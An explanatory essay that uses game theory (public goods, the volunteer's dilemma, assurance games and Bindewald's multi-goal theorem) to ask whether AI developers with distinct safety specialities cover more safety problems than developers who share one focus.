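# Do Distinct Safety Specialities Among AI Developers Lead to More Safety Problems Being Covered?

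## The question, and the game theory it needs

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents or unintended behaviour. The companies that build the leading AI models (developers, for short) do a good deal of this research themselves. Much of it is voluntary, meaning that no law, contract or penalty compels it. The field contains several separate problems, and solving one may do little for the others, so each developer has to decide which problems its people should work on.

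If all developers decide in the same way, they may all work on one problem and leave another neglected. Developers do best when each cares most about a different problem, but only under some conditions. Identifying those conditions takes a little game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

Take four developers and four safety problems:

- Understanding a model's internals: working out, from the numbers inside a model, how it arrives at its outputs.
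- Resistance to misuse: making a model hard to turn to criminal or violent ends, even for a user who sets out to trick it.
- Honesty: getting a model's statements to match the information it has.
- Secure test environments: building sealed-off computer systems in which a model under test cannot reach the outside world.

Researchers already divide along similar lines. Hendrycks observes in the series *Pragmatic AI Safety* that honest AI is well known in the AI safety community, while adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail) is well known in the broader machine-learning community.

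Suppose each problem takes 100 units of effort to solve, and anything less achieves nothing. This amount is the problem's threshold. A developer's motivation towards a problem is the most effort it would put in to see that problem solved. Coverage is the share of the four problems that somebody solves, and full coverage means all four are solved. The developers have distinct specialities when each cares most about a different problem, and a shared focus when they all have the same priorities.

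### Public goods and free riding

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and if nobody can shut others out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* counts scientific ideas among them, at least where no patent applies. A published method for making models more honest fits the description: a competitor that copies it takes nothing away from the inventor. (Whether competitors do copy it is a separate matter from whether anyone finds it.)

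The same entry has a small example with a threshold. Bob and Sally could pay for a radio station that costs 150, and each would give up to 100 to have it. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth building. If both contribute, they pay 75 each. If only one does, that person pays the whole 150. Bob's gain comes first in each cell:

| | Sally contributes | Sally does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bob contributes | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
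| Bob does not | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

Bob is better off keeping his money whatever Sally does, and the same is true for Sally. So nobody builds the station, although both would rather share its cost than go without it. Game theorists call this payoff pattern the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Free riding means benefiting from something while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two harms that the temptation to free ride can cause. Sometimes a few people produce the good while the rest benefit without contributing. Sometimes nobody produces it, which is still a free rider problem even though nobody is free riding. Only the second harm matters for coverage. If one developer solves a safety problem and three others benefit without contributing, the three may be behaving unfairly, but the problem is still solved.

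The outcome in which neither pays is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) test for one by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their choices at once. The outcome in which both pay fails this test, because Bob would withdraw on hearing that Sally would pay. The concept shows which outcomes will be hard to keep up, but an equilibrium is not always a good forecast of behaviour. Holt and Roth note that people in experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma often manage to cooperate to some degree.

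If Sally's motivation rises from 100 to 200 and Bob's stays the same, Sally would pay the full 150 herself rather than go without, because she would still gain 50. The only equilibrium is then that Sally builds the station and Bob listens for free. One sufficiently motivated actor can provide the good without any agreement or punishment. Most of the case for distinct specialities depends on this effect.

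### When a contributor needs company, and when one is enough

Players can fail to cooperate even when none of them wants to free ride. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, compares two games, and Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, summarises the difference. In Sen's "isolation paradox", a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. In the "assurance problem", each player wants to cooperate if all the others do, and otherwise wants to defect.

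The best-known assurance game is the stag hunt, from a story in Rousseau. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives it these payoffs for a hunter with one partner:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| You hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A hunter who expects the partner to hunt stag has no reason to hunt hare, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the partner will do. Stag is the better choice only if the partner will hunt stag with a probability above three quarters, since a successful stag hunt is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3. The required confidence rises with the number of hunters. If four hunters must all take part, and each decides independently, a hunter needs to be about 91% sure of each of the other three.

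Whether a game is easy or hard often depends just on how the players' efforts combine. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, describes two men in a rowboat with a hot dinner across the lake. If they sit one behind the other, each with a full set of oars, each will row whatever the other does, and cooperation is easy. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man rowing alone takes the boat in circles, so they are in a stag hunt.

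At the other extreme, a single contributor is enough. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, give the example of a broken traffic signal on a busy road. One phone call to the authorities would help every commuter, but each would rather someone else made it, and if they all leave it to someone else, the signal stays broken. Diekmann (1985) named this game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* and pointed out that, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, it has no choice that is best regardless of what the others do.

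The volunteer's dilemma has a simple solution when the actors are all alike. Let the good be worth *b* to each of *n* actors, let volunteering reduce an actor's payoff by *c*, and let *q* be the chance that any given actor stays out. Volunteering yields *b* − *c* for certain. Staying out yields *b* unless all the others stay out too, so its average payoff is *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). In an equilibrium where all actors randomize with the same probabilities, the two payoffs must be equal, so *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody volunteers is then *q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

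If a safety problem is worth 200 to each developer and costs 100 to solve, it goes unsolved 25% of the time with two developers and about 40% with four. As the group grows, the figure approaches 50%. In theory, then, adding equally keen developers makes the problem more likely to go unsolved. Experiments only partly support this. According to the review in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), people volunteer less often in larger groups, but experimenters typically find no drop in the chance that somebody volunteers.

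The game also has asymmetric equilibria, in which one particular actor volunteers and the rest stay out. There is always a volunteer in these equilibria, but if the actors are identical, nothing about them determines which one it should be.

*Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analysed a family of games that includes both the assurance game and the volunteer's dilemma. Each of *n* actors can make a fixed contribution, and the group gets the good if at least *k* of them do. When *k* is 1 this is the volunteer's dilemma, and when *k* equals *n* it is an assurance game. Nöldeke and Peña studied the cases in between in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (2020), again for identical actors who cannot assign roles. They proved that in the best equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, the chance of success falls as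 the group grows. In one of their examples, the good needs six contributors and a contribution costs a fifth of the benefit. Groups of up to 22 have some chance of success, but in any larger group nobody contributes.

### Three kinds of shared focus

"All developers have the same priorities" can describe three different situations, and the comparison with distinct specialities comes out differently for each. In the running example, strong concern about a problem means a motivation of 200 towards it, and moderate concern means a motivation of 50.

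| Arrangement | Each developer's motivation | Total per developer | What kind of game results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct specialities | 200 for its own problem, 0 for the rest | 200 | Each problem has one developer that will pay regardless |
| Strong concern for one problem | 200 for the same problem, 0 for the rest | 200 | A volunteer's dilemma on one problem, no effort on three |
| Moderate concern for all | 50 for every problem | 200 | An assurance game on every problem |
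| Strong concern for all | 200 for every problem | 800 | A volunteer's dilemma on every problem, if staff are plentiful |

With distinct specialities, a developer has no one to free ride on, because nobody else would contribute to solving its problem. It also doesn't need assurance that others will contribute, because it can meet the threshold alone. Bindewald (2015), in *Achieving Multiple Goals via Voluntary Efforts and Motivation Asymmetry*, turned this intuition into a theorem about games with several goals. Bindewald and Atallah (2017), in *Achieving multiple goals via voluntary efforts and motivation asymmetry*, applied the approach to winemakers deciding whether to control disease in their vineyards.

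Of the alternatives to distinct specialities, having every developer care strongly about the same problem is the weakest. The setup guarantees that the other three problems go untouched, and even the shared problem may go unsolved while each developer waits for another to act.

A stronger alternative to distinct specialities is for every developer to care moderately about every problem. No developer would contribute 100 to solve a problem it values at 50. But if all four contribute 25 to each problem, every problem reaches its threshold and every developer gains 25 on each. If each can give only 25 or nothing, one withdrawal leaves the problem below its threshold, so contributing is worthwhile as long as the other three do. Full coverage is therefore an equilibrium, but so is no coverage. Distinct specialities have the same best outcome but reach it more reliably, because no developer has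 to trust the others to contribute.

Strong concern for all is a different sort of comparison because it assumes four times as much motivation. The groups that Bindewald compares in tables all have the same total motivation for a given size, which is a fairer test of how priorities should be distributed. Still, strong concern for all cannot be left out, because it is what people are calling for when they ask every developer to take every problem seriously.

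How well it does depends on how much staff each developer has. If each has enough to tackle all four problems, each problem is a volunteer's dilemma and, by the formula above, stays unsolved about 40% of the time. If each has only 100 units, no developer gains by sitting idle, because it would save 100 but lose a solution worth 200 that no one else has the staff to provide. If each developer puts its 100 units into a single problem, the equilibria are the 24 ways of assigning each developer a different problem. All 24 cover every problem, so the developers only need to know which one they are in, and a public list of who is working on what could be enough for that.

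### What four developers cover by choice and by chance

If we ignore incentives and assume that each developer takes exactly one problem and solves it, distinct specialities cover all four problems, while a single common priority covers only one.

The case where each developer picks a problem at random, independently of the others, falls between these. The four developers can choose in 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 equally likely ways. They cover all four problems in 24 of these (about 9%), three problems in 144, two in 84 and only one in 4. On average, they cover 2.73 problems.

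If developers choose their priorities independently instead of all sharing one, the number of problems covered rises from 1 to 2.73 on average, which closes most of the gap to full coverage. Reliably covering all four takes more than independence, because independent choices match developers to problems one to one less than a tenth of the time. Adding developers can partly make up for the lack of a neat division. Eight developers choosing at random cover all four problems about 62% of the time, though with twice the effort.

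### Several problems, or several approaches to one

An older argument for diversity in safety research sounds much like the argument for distinct specialities. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) urged research teams to work from different assumptions, since nobody knows what advanced AI systems will look like. One such assumption is that future systems will resemble present ones, which favours experiments on current models over theory. Another concerns whether to define a safety concept directly or have a system learn it from human feedback. Krakovna expected some of the work to prove useless, but argued that varying the assumptions makes it more likely that "at least some of us will be right".

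That is a case for trying several approaches to one problem, where one success is enough, but coverage requires a success on every problem. Suppose each developer has a 30% chance of solving the problem it works on, independently of the others. Four developers working on the same problem have a 76% chance of solving it. If each takes a different problem, they solve more problems on average (1.2 against 0.76), but each problem has only a 30% chance of being solved, and the chance of solving all four is less than 1%. If one problem matters more than about twice as much as each of the others, putting all four developers on it is better on average.

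The 76% also depends on the four attempts being independent. If the teams share a mistaken assumption, they fail together, and their joint chance of success is no better than a single team's 30%. This is why Krakovna wanted the assumptions to vary. Distinct specialities don't prevent this, because four developers could divide the problems perfectly between them and still all wrongly assume that future systems will resemble today's.

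## The proof that one devoted actor per goal is enough, and its limits

Most theory about public goods deals with one good at a time, but groups usually have several goals. Bindewald gives the example of a family that has to raise children and earn money, and analyses such cases by extending the assurance game to any number of actors and goals.

Each actor decides how much to contribute to each goal, choosing from a fixed menu of amounts. Let *d*ᵢⱼ be actor *i*'s contribution to goal *j*. Every goal has its own threshold *g*ⱼ, and nobody gets back contributions that fall short of it. Actor *i*'s motivation towards goal *j* is *w*ᵢⱼ. It can come from money, from conviction or from both, since all that counts is what the actor would pay. The actor's payoff is

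*u*ᵢ = −Σⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ · *A*ⱼ

where *A*ⱼ is 1 if the group achieves goal *j* and 0 if it doesn't. So an actor loses everything it contributes, to any goal, and gains the full value of every goal the group achieves, including those it paid nothing for. That second part is what makes free riding possible.

Bindewald calls the table of all the *w*ᵢⱼ the motivation matrix. For the four developers and four safety problems, distinct specialities might look like this, with a little concern for the other problems added to make the example less stark:

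| | Internals | Misuse | Honesty | Test environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 200 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Developer 2 | 10 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Developer 3 | 10 | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| Developer 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 200 |

Each problem still costs 100. If every developer pays for its own problem, each ends up with 200 + 30 − 100 = 130.

### The theorem and its proof

Bindewald's main result is the "importance of being different" theorem. It has these conditions:

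- There are as many actors as goals, and each actor has one goal of its own.
- Each actor values its own goal at more than the threshold.
- Each actor values every other goal at less than the smallest contribution it could make to it.
- All the goals have the same threshold.
- An actor can contribute nothing to a goal, and the most it can contribute is exactly the threshold.

Under these conditions the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. In it, each actor contributes everything its own goal requires and nothing to the others, and the group achieves every goal.

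The proof rules out choices that no sensible actor would make. A choice is strictly dominated if some other choice gives the actor a higher payoff whatever everyone else does. Such choices never appear in an equilibrium, so we can delete them and repeat the process on the smaller game that remains.

Suppose developers in the example contribute in steps of 25. Developer 1 values the honesty problem at 10. If it switched from contributing 25 or more to contributing nothing, it would save at least 25 and lose at most 10, even if its withdrawal made the project fail. Contributing to honesty is therefore strictly dominated for Developer 1. The same reasoning applies to Developers 2 and 4, and to every other problem that isn't a developer's own.

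After these deletions, only Developer 3 might still pay for honesty. If it pays 0, 25, 50 or 75, the problem stays unsolved and anything it paid is wasted. If it pays 100, it gets something worth 200, so paying 100 beats every other option. Each developer now has one choice left, and together these choices are the equilibrium. The argument also rules out equilibria in which developers randomize, because no developer would put any probability on a strictly dominated choice.

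Bindewald illustrates the result with children who have to look after a group of pets. If no child is especially attached to any animal, one child's neglect may tempt the others to stop too. If each child loves a different animal, they all keep going whatever the others do.

This works even if the developers know very little about each other. Developer 1 can decide to stay out of honesty research without any view of what its rivals are doing. Developer 3 has to recognise only that nobody else will work on honesty. This is much less than the trust an assurance game requires, but Developer 3 might still hold back if it wrongly believed that a rival was already working on honesty. A Nash equilibrium does not account for such mistakes.

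### Which conditions do the work

If some actor is both able and willing to provide everything a goal requires on its own, the group achieves that goal in every pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning every equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. This condition is enough to secure coverage. Most of the theorem's conditions are there to make the equilibrium unique.

Suppose the goal fails in equilibrium even though one actor could contribute the full 100 and values the goal at 200. By raising its contribution to 100, that actor would give up at most 100 more and gain 200. It would therefore want to change its choice, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. This argument doesn't require equal thresholds or equal numbers of actors and goals.

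The converse also holds, leaving aside exact ties. If no actor is both able and willing to achieve the goal alone, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody contributes to it. When nobody else contributes, an actor would have to supply everything the goal requires, which by assumption no actor is both able and willing to do. The group may still achieve the goal in another equilibrium, but this is not guaranteed.

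Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) set out this idea for a single good fifty years before the theorem. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain from providing the good even while bearing the full cost. Such a group can get the good without any agreement or organisation. In an "intermediate" group, no member would provide the good alone, but each member's contribution is still noticeable to others. This group may or may not get the good, and it needs at least tacit coordination to do so. Olson expected small groups whose members have very unequal interests in a good to be the most likely to get it, because one member is then more likely to care enough to provide it. Bindewald's theorem describes a group that is privileged with respect to every goal, with a different member responsible for each.

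Matching actors to goals one to one only determines who contributes. Suppose Developer 1 values all four problems at 200 each and the other three developers value them at nothing. Developer 1 would then contribute 400 in total, gain 800, and cover all four problems alone. The group's total motivation would be 800, the same as if four specialists each valued one problem at 200, so the two groups do equally well by the measure Bindewald uses to compare them. This happens because the game limits how much an actor can contribute to each goal, but not how much it can contribute in total.

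The requirement that actors care very little about each other's goals removes equilibria in which a specialist gambles on getting help. Suppose solving the honesty problem requires a total contribution of 100, developers can each contribute 0, 50 or 100, the honesty specialist values a solution at 125 and one other developer values it at 75. There are two pure equilibria, one in which the specialist contributes all 100 and one in which each contributes 50, and both solve the problem. But there is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the actors randomize. The specialist contributes only 50 two thirds of the time, hoping that the other developer will add the rest, and the other developer does so 60% of the time. They fail when the specialist contributes 50 and the other developer contributes nothing, which happens in about 27% of cases. If the other developer had valued a solution at less than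 50, the specialist would have known that no help was coming and would have contributed the full 100.

So differences in priorities don't guarantee coverage. If four developers each value a different problem at 80 and the rest at zero, no problem has anyone who cares enough about it. Bindewald (2017), in *A survey suggests individual priorities are virtually unique*, followed up the theorem by asking people to divide resources among economic growth, poverty reduction, health and environmental protection. Their answers varied widely, and Bindewald argued that this diversity can be viewed as evidence that society resembles the game in the theorem. But the way people divide a given pot shows only which goals they rank higher. The theorem depends on whether anyone would bear the whole cost of their favourite goal, which the survey didn't measure.

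The same distinction appears in an application to farming. *Specification of Spatial-Dynamic Externalities and Implications for Strategic Behavior in Disease Control* (Atallah, Gómez and Conrad, 2017) modelled two neighbouring vineyards exposed to an infectious disease and found that a bigger gap between their grape prices lowered their combined payoff. Bindewald and Atallah applied the multi-goal game to winemakers and concluded that outcomes need not depend on differences in grape value, and that differences in motivation could be the more general cause.

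### When each actor can afford only one goal

Real developers have limited staff, so the assumption of unlimited spending is unrealistic. Suppose each developer can put at most 100 units into safety in total, enough to solve one problem. This limit doesn't affect the four specialists, because none of them spends more than 100 in the theorem's equilibrium. But a lone generalist can now solve only one of the four problems. Covering all four therefore requires several motivated developers, which it didn't in Bindewald's game.

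Limited staff also give narrow concern an advantage over broad concern. Take two developers and two problems. Developer X values honesty at 210 and resistance to misuse at 200. Developer Y values honesty at 200 and misuse at nothing. There are two pure equilibria:

- Y works on honesty and X works on misuse, so they solve both problems.
- X works on honesty and Y does nothing, so misuse goes unsolved.

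In the second case, X won't switch to misuse, because it would have to give up honesty, which it values slightly more. Y won't start on honesty, because X has already solved it. If X had the resources for both problems, it would solve misuse as well. If X cared only about misuse, it would have left honesty to Y, and the only equilibrium would be the good one. So it would help here if X cared less about honesty, even though honesty is a worthwhile goal and X is the only developer that cares about both problems.

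How the budgets are spread among the actors can matter as much as their total. *Combinatorial Civic Crowdfunding with Budgeted Agents* (Damle, Padala and Gujar, 2022) studies residents who pledge money to several public projects, such as playgrounds and libraries, each with a target cost. To discourage free riding, an organiser promises that if a project misses its target, contributors will get a refund plus a bonus proportional to their pledge. With one project and unlimited budgets, this guarantees that the residents fund the project in equilibrium. With several projects and limited budgets, funding is no longer guaranteed, even if the residents together have enough money for every project. Residents with small budgets can't pay their share, so richer ones would have to make up the difference, and at some point they gain more by letting the project fail and collecting the bonus. The guarantee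 still holds if every resident can afford a suitable share of every project.

The bonus gives contributors a reason to welcome failure that Bindewald's actors don't have, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but the underlying difficulty does. Four developers with 400 units of staff between them have enough in total to cover all four problems. But if one has 340 units and the others have 20 each, the three small developers can't staff their specialities, however much they care about them.

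### Two devoted actors for the same goal

In theory, adding a second devoted actor when one already guarantees a goal can make the goal less likely to be met, because the two are then in a volunteer's dilemma, where each may leave the work to the other. The dilemma is worst when the goal is worth only slightly more than the effort needed to achieve it.

Bindewald's computed examples use a cost of 1 and a strong motivation of 1.25. If two such devoted actors each contribute either the full cost or nothing, they are in a volunteer's dilemma, and in the mixed equilibrium each has a 1/1.25 = 0.8 chance of holding back. The chance that both hold back is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the group achieves the goal only 36% of the time, whereas a single devoted actor would achieve it every time. With four devoted actors, the group's success rate falls to about 26%.

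The actors gain nothing from this, since each gets 0.25 on average in the mixed equilibrium, the same as it would get by contributing for certain.

Olson noted in a footnote that every member of a privileged group might refuse to contribute, mistakenly assuming that another member would provide the good. He thought it unlikely that they would all keep making this mistake forever. If he was right, shared concern would delay a solution more than prevent it, although a delay may matter a great deal if developers have to solve a safety problem before they release a model.

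*Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann 1993) analyses a game in which actors differ in their costs or in how much they value the good. In the mixed equilibrium, the keener actor is less likely to act. With two actors, each holds back with a probability equal to the other's ratio of cost to value. Suppose one developer's motivation (value divided by cost) rises from 1.25 to 2 while the other's stays at 1.25. The keener developer still acts only 20% of the time, while the less keen one now acts 50% of the time. In Diekmann's example, three bystanders see someone drowning and only one of them can swim, yet the swimmer is the least likely to jump in.

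Diekmann found this implausible and preferred the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who need to coordinate look for something that stands out. If one actor has the most to gain or the least to lose from volunteering, everyone can see who ought to do it. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's formal theory of how to choose among equilibria picks the same outcome. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, add that this outcome is evolutionarily stable, unlike the mixed equilibrium. On this view, the strongest actor volunteers whatever the size of the group, and nobody has to appoint a leader.

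*An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, by Myatt and Wallace, models players who revise their choices over time and sometimes get them wrong. In this model, the actor that ends up volunteering may be a relatively high-cost one whose behaviour is more stable, rather than the one with the lowest cost. In both accounts exactly one actor volunteers in the long run, so the disagreement about which one doesn't affect coverage.

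If these theories are right, developers' priorities can differ much less than the theorem requires. Developers could all care about honesty enough to pay for work on it, as long as one of them visibly cared more. The theorem's advantage is that it doesn't rely on any theory about how actors choose among equilibria.

### The groups that Bindewald computed

The theorem covers one special arrangement. To see how others compare, Bindewald wrote a program that finds all the pure equilibria for groups of two to five actors with up to three goals. With two goals, an actor can contribute 0, 0.5 or 1 to each. The threshold for each goal is the number of actors divided by the number of goals, so larger groups face costlier goals. There are three types of actor:

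- Type A has a motivation of 1.25 towards goal 1 and 0.25 towards goal 2.
- Type B has a motivation of 0.25 towards goal 1 and 1.25 towards goal 2.
- Type O has a motivation of 0.75 towards both.

All three have a total motivation of 1.5. Bindewald gives each group four scores. The *mean* score is the share of goals achieved, averaged over all the equilibria. The *all-goals* score is the share of equilibria in which the group achieves every goal. The *defection* score is the mean score after one member has stopped caring about either goal, averaged over which member it is. The *variable-load* score is the mean score when one goal has become one unit harder or easier, averaged over the possible cases. These are some of the groups, all with two goals:

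| Group | Mean | All goals | Defection | Variable load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| AA | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| OO | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| AOB | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| OOO | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| AAB | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| AABB | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| OOOO | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| AAAA | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
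| AAAB | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

With two actors, specialists do better. Each goal costs 1, which a specialist can pay alone, so the theorem applies and AB achieves both goals in its only equilibrium. In the group OO, each actor values a goal at only 0.75, so neither would pay for one alone. Each goal therefore has two stable outcomes: the actors split the cost, or neither contributes. This gives four equilibria across the two goals, and the pair achieves both goals in only one of them.

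With four actors the advantage disappears. Each goal now costs 2, and no actor can contribute more than 1 to it, so even the most devoted specialist needs a partner. Consider goal 1 in the group AABB. The two Bs won't contribute, because the smallest contribution is 0.5 and they value the goal at 0.25. If both As pay 1, they achieve the goal and each gains 0.25, so neither wants to withdraw. If neither pays, neither can rescue the goal alone, so that is stable too. The same is true of goal 2 and the two Bs. The four equilibria are therefore:

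| | The Bs both pay | The Bs pay nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The As both pay | Both goals | Goal 1 only |
| The As pay nothing | Goal 2 only | No goals |

On average across the equilibria, the group achieves half the goals, and it achieves both in a quarter of them. OOOO gets the same two scores for a different reason. Each goal succeeds if all four actors contribute 0.5 and fails if none contributes. In Olson's terms, both groups are intermediate with respect to both goals. Specialisation has divided one assurance game among four actors into two assurance games between pairs, but the actors still need assurance.

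The smaller games still have an advantage, because relying on one partner is a little easier than relying on three, though different numbers could reverse this. An A should contribute 1 to a goal worth 1.25 only if it is more than 80% sure that its partner will contribute. An O should contribute 0.5 to a goal worth 0.75 only if it is more than two thirds sure that *all three* others will contribute, which means being about 87% sure of each if they decide independently.

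With three actors, each goal requires a total contribution of 1.5, and the unevenly divided specialist groups, AAB and its mirror ABB, have the lowest mean score of any group. In AAB, the single B can't reach 1.5 alone and gets no help, so goal 2 always fails. The two As have three stable outcomes for goal 1: the first contributes 1 and the second 0.5, the reverse, or neither contributes. They achieve the goal in two of these three outcomes, so the average over both goals is a third. Replacing one A with an O raises the score to 0.50, because the O is willing to add 0.5 to either specialist's 1. When specialists fall slightly short of achieving a goal alone, a generalist who will make up the difference for any of them helps more than a second specialist in the same subject.

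AAAB is in a similar position, since its lone B can't supply the two units that goal 2 requires. Yet it has the highest variable-load score of any four-actor group. If goal 2 requires one unit less, B can achieve it alone and does so in every equilibrium, and the group's mean score rises from 0.43 to 0.93. Bindewald suggests a similar approach to environmental protection, which most people rank below economic growth. The committed minority could adopt a less ambitious environmental goal that it can achieve by itself, instead of trying to persuade the majority to care equally about both. A developer with a neglected speciality could likewise look for a part of the problem that is worth solving separately and that it has the staff to finish, though this doesn't help if only the complete solution is worth anything.

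Across all the groups in the computation, those with very different members tended to do better when there were as many actors as goals. With two goals and more than two actors, they did better, worse or about the same depending on the group's total motivation. Bindewald measured diversity by comparing the two least similar members, so AABB and AAAB count as equally diverse, even though AAAB leaves goal 2 to one actor who can't achieve it alone.

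When a goal needs several contributors, differences between them can prevent success. In *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions*, Chen, Tao and Yu (2021) analysed a single project to which each actor gives either everything it has or nothing. If the contributions reach a threshold, each actor gets back its own fixed fraction of the total. In one example, three actors have 2 each, a fourth has 9, and the threshold is 10, so the project can't succeed without the fourth actor. That actor's fraction is one half, so even if everyone contributes, it gives 9 and gets back only 7.5 of the total of 15. It therefore gives nothing, and the project fails even though the group has enough resources, because the actor that holds most of them doesn't value the project enough. The fractions in this model are always below one, so no actor would ever complete the project alone, and the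 kind of actor on which Bindewald's theorem depends can't exist.

### Losing a specialist

A goal with only one devoted actor is at risk because that actor may leave, run out of money or lose interest, and nobody else values the goal enough to step in. If one of the four developers in the running example drops out, coverage falls from four problems to three while that developer is gone.

However, the other three developers carry on as before because they never depended on the one that left. The defection scores reflect this. When one member stops caring, AB drops from 1.00 to 0.50 and OO drops from 0.50 to zero. In AABB, losing an A leaves the other A unable to achieve goal 1, but the Bs still have an even chance on goal 2, which gives a score of 0.25. OOOO scores zero because three contributions of 0.5 don't add up to 2.

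That zero depends partly on which contributions are allowed. The three remaining Os value each goal at 0.75, so together they would contribute up to 2.25 to a goal that requires 2. If each could raise its contribution per goal from 0.5 to two thirds, they could still achieve both goals and be better off. But the next contribution allowed after 0.5 is 1, which is more than an O will give. With finer steps, OOOO would have an equilibrium with full coverage even after losing a member, unlike AABB. The Os would have to agree on the new shares, which may be hard, but Bindewald's scores overstate how fragile moderate shared concern is.

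AAAA has the best defection score of the four-actor groups, at 0.43, because any three of its members can still achieve goal 1 and none would have contributed to goal 2 anyway. Bindewald describes such groups as reliably achieving one goal while ignoring the other, which is a poor result for someone who wants both goals covered.

A backup for each specialist would protect against losing that specialist. The backup has to be willing to take on the whole goal alone if the specialist disappears, so while both are present they face a volunteer's dilemma, in which each may wait for the other to act. The theories of Schelling and of Harsanyi and Selten suggest making the backup clearly less motivated than the specialist, so that both know who should act first. But each developer would then need substantial motivation to work on at least two problems, and enough spare staff to take on the second.

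### What the scores depend on

Bindewald averages over equilibria as if they were all equally likely, but acknowledges experiments showing that groups don't choose equilibria with equal probability and don't necessarily choose the best one. This assumption doesn't affect the results for AB, which has only one equilibrium. The results for AABB and OOOO depend on it completely, because both groups would achieve everything if they always reached their best equilibrium and nothing if they always reached their worst.

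The averaging also overstates how well AAAA does. Its four members can split the contributions needed for goal 1 in 19 ways, each an equilibrium, and in one further equilibrium nobody contributes. Counting all 20 equally gives the group a 95% chance of achieving goal 1 and a mean score of 0.475 over the two goals. But having 19 possible splits doesn't make the members 19 times as likely to agree on one. It might just as well make agreement harder, since each member would prefer a split in which it contributes nothing.

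Bindewald's program searches only for pure equilibria, and this also favours groups with a shared focus. AA achieves goal 1 in each of its pure equilibria but fails 64% of the time in its mixed equilibrium, which the scores leave out. AB has no mixed equilibrium, so the omission doesn't affect its score.

The groups are also small, and Bindewald warns against extending the results to much larger ones. The number of cases grows very quickly. With five actors, three goals and three possible contributions to each goal, there are more than 14 million combinations of choices for every set of motivations, and Bindewald left that case out because of the computing time. Four actors with four goals, as in the running example, would have about 43 million. The theorem covers that case, but there is no table of alternatives for it.

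Finally, Bindewald assumes that an actor devoted to one goal doesn't try to stop others from achieving theirs. Contributions in the game can't be negative, so even an actor that would be worse off if the group achieved some goal can only refuse to help. The proof would still hold for a group full of such actors. Outside the model, a developer could hire away the researchers working on a rival's speciality, and one devoted actor would then no longer be enough.

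## When safety comes in degrees or only works as a whole

Bindewald's theorem treats each safety problem as either solved or unsolved, but a lot of safety work succeeds by degrees. A filter that stops nine in ten attempts at misuse is better than one that stops half, and worse than one that stops 99 in 100. In other cases, solving three problems out of four may achieve nothing because the harm can still happen through the fourth. Distinct specialities still help when safety comes in degrees, though the improvement is gradual, but they lose their main advantage when safety works only as a whole.

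### When nobody knows the threshold

A problem with a threshold can behave as if it came in degrees if nobody knows where the threshold is. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, trace this idea to Shmuel Nitzan and Richard Romano. Their example is a firm fighting a court case that will set a precedent for other firms. Spending more on the case makes winning more likely, but nobody knows how much is enough. The chance of success then mathematically replaces the amount of the public good. With enough uncertainty, there is only one equilibrium, in which the actors contribute too little.

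This changes the results for the four developers considerably. Suppose *G* units of effort solve a problem with probability 1 − e^(−*G*/100). Then 100 units succeed 63% of the time, and each further unit adds less than the one before. A developer with a motivation of 200 gains 2e^(−*G*/100) from one more unit and gives up 1 to provide it. It stops adding effort when the gain falls to 1, at about 69 units, which gives a 50% chance of success.

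The last column below shows the chance of success if the developers had enough staff and chose their efforts to maximise their combined payoff.

| Arrangement | Effort per problem in equilibrium | Chance of success | Chance that would be best for them jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct specialities (200 for its own problem, 0 for the rest) | 69 | 50% | 50% |
| Strong concern for one problem (200) | 69 on that one, 0 on the rest | 50% on that one | 87.5% on that one |
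| Moderate concern for all (50 each) | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Strong concern for all (200 each) | 69 | 50% | 87.5% |

Moderately concerned developers do much worse here than with a known threshold, where they could achieve full coverage if they trusted each other. The first unit of effort is worth only 0.5 to a developer with a motivation of 50, whatever the others do, so none of them contributes. Trust doesn't help, because one more contribution never completes the project.

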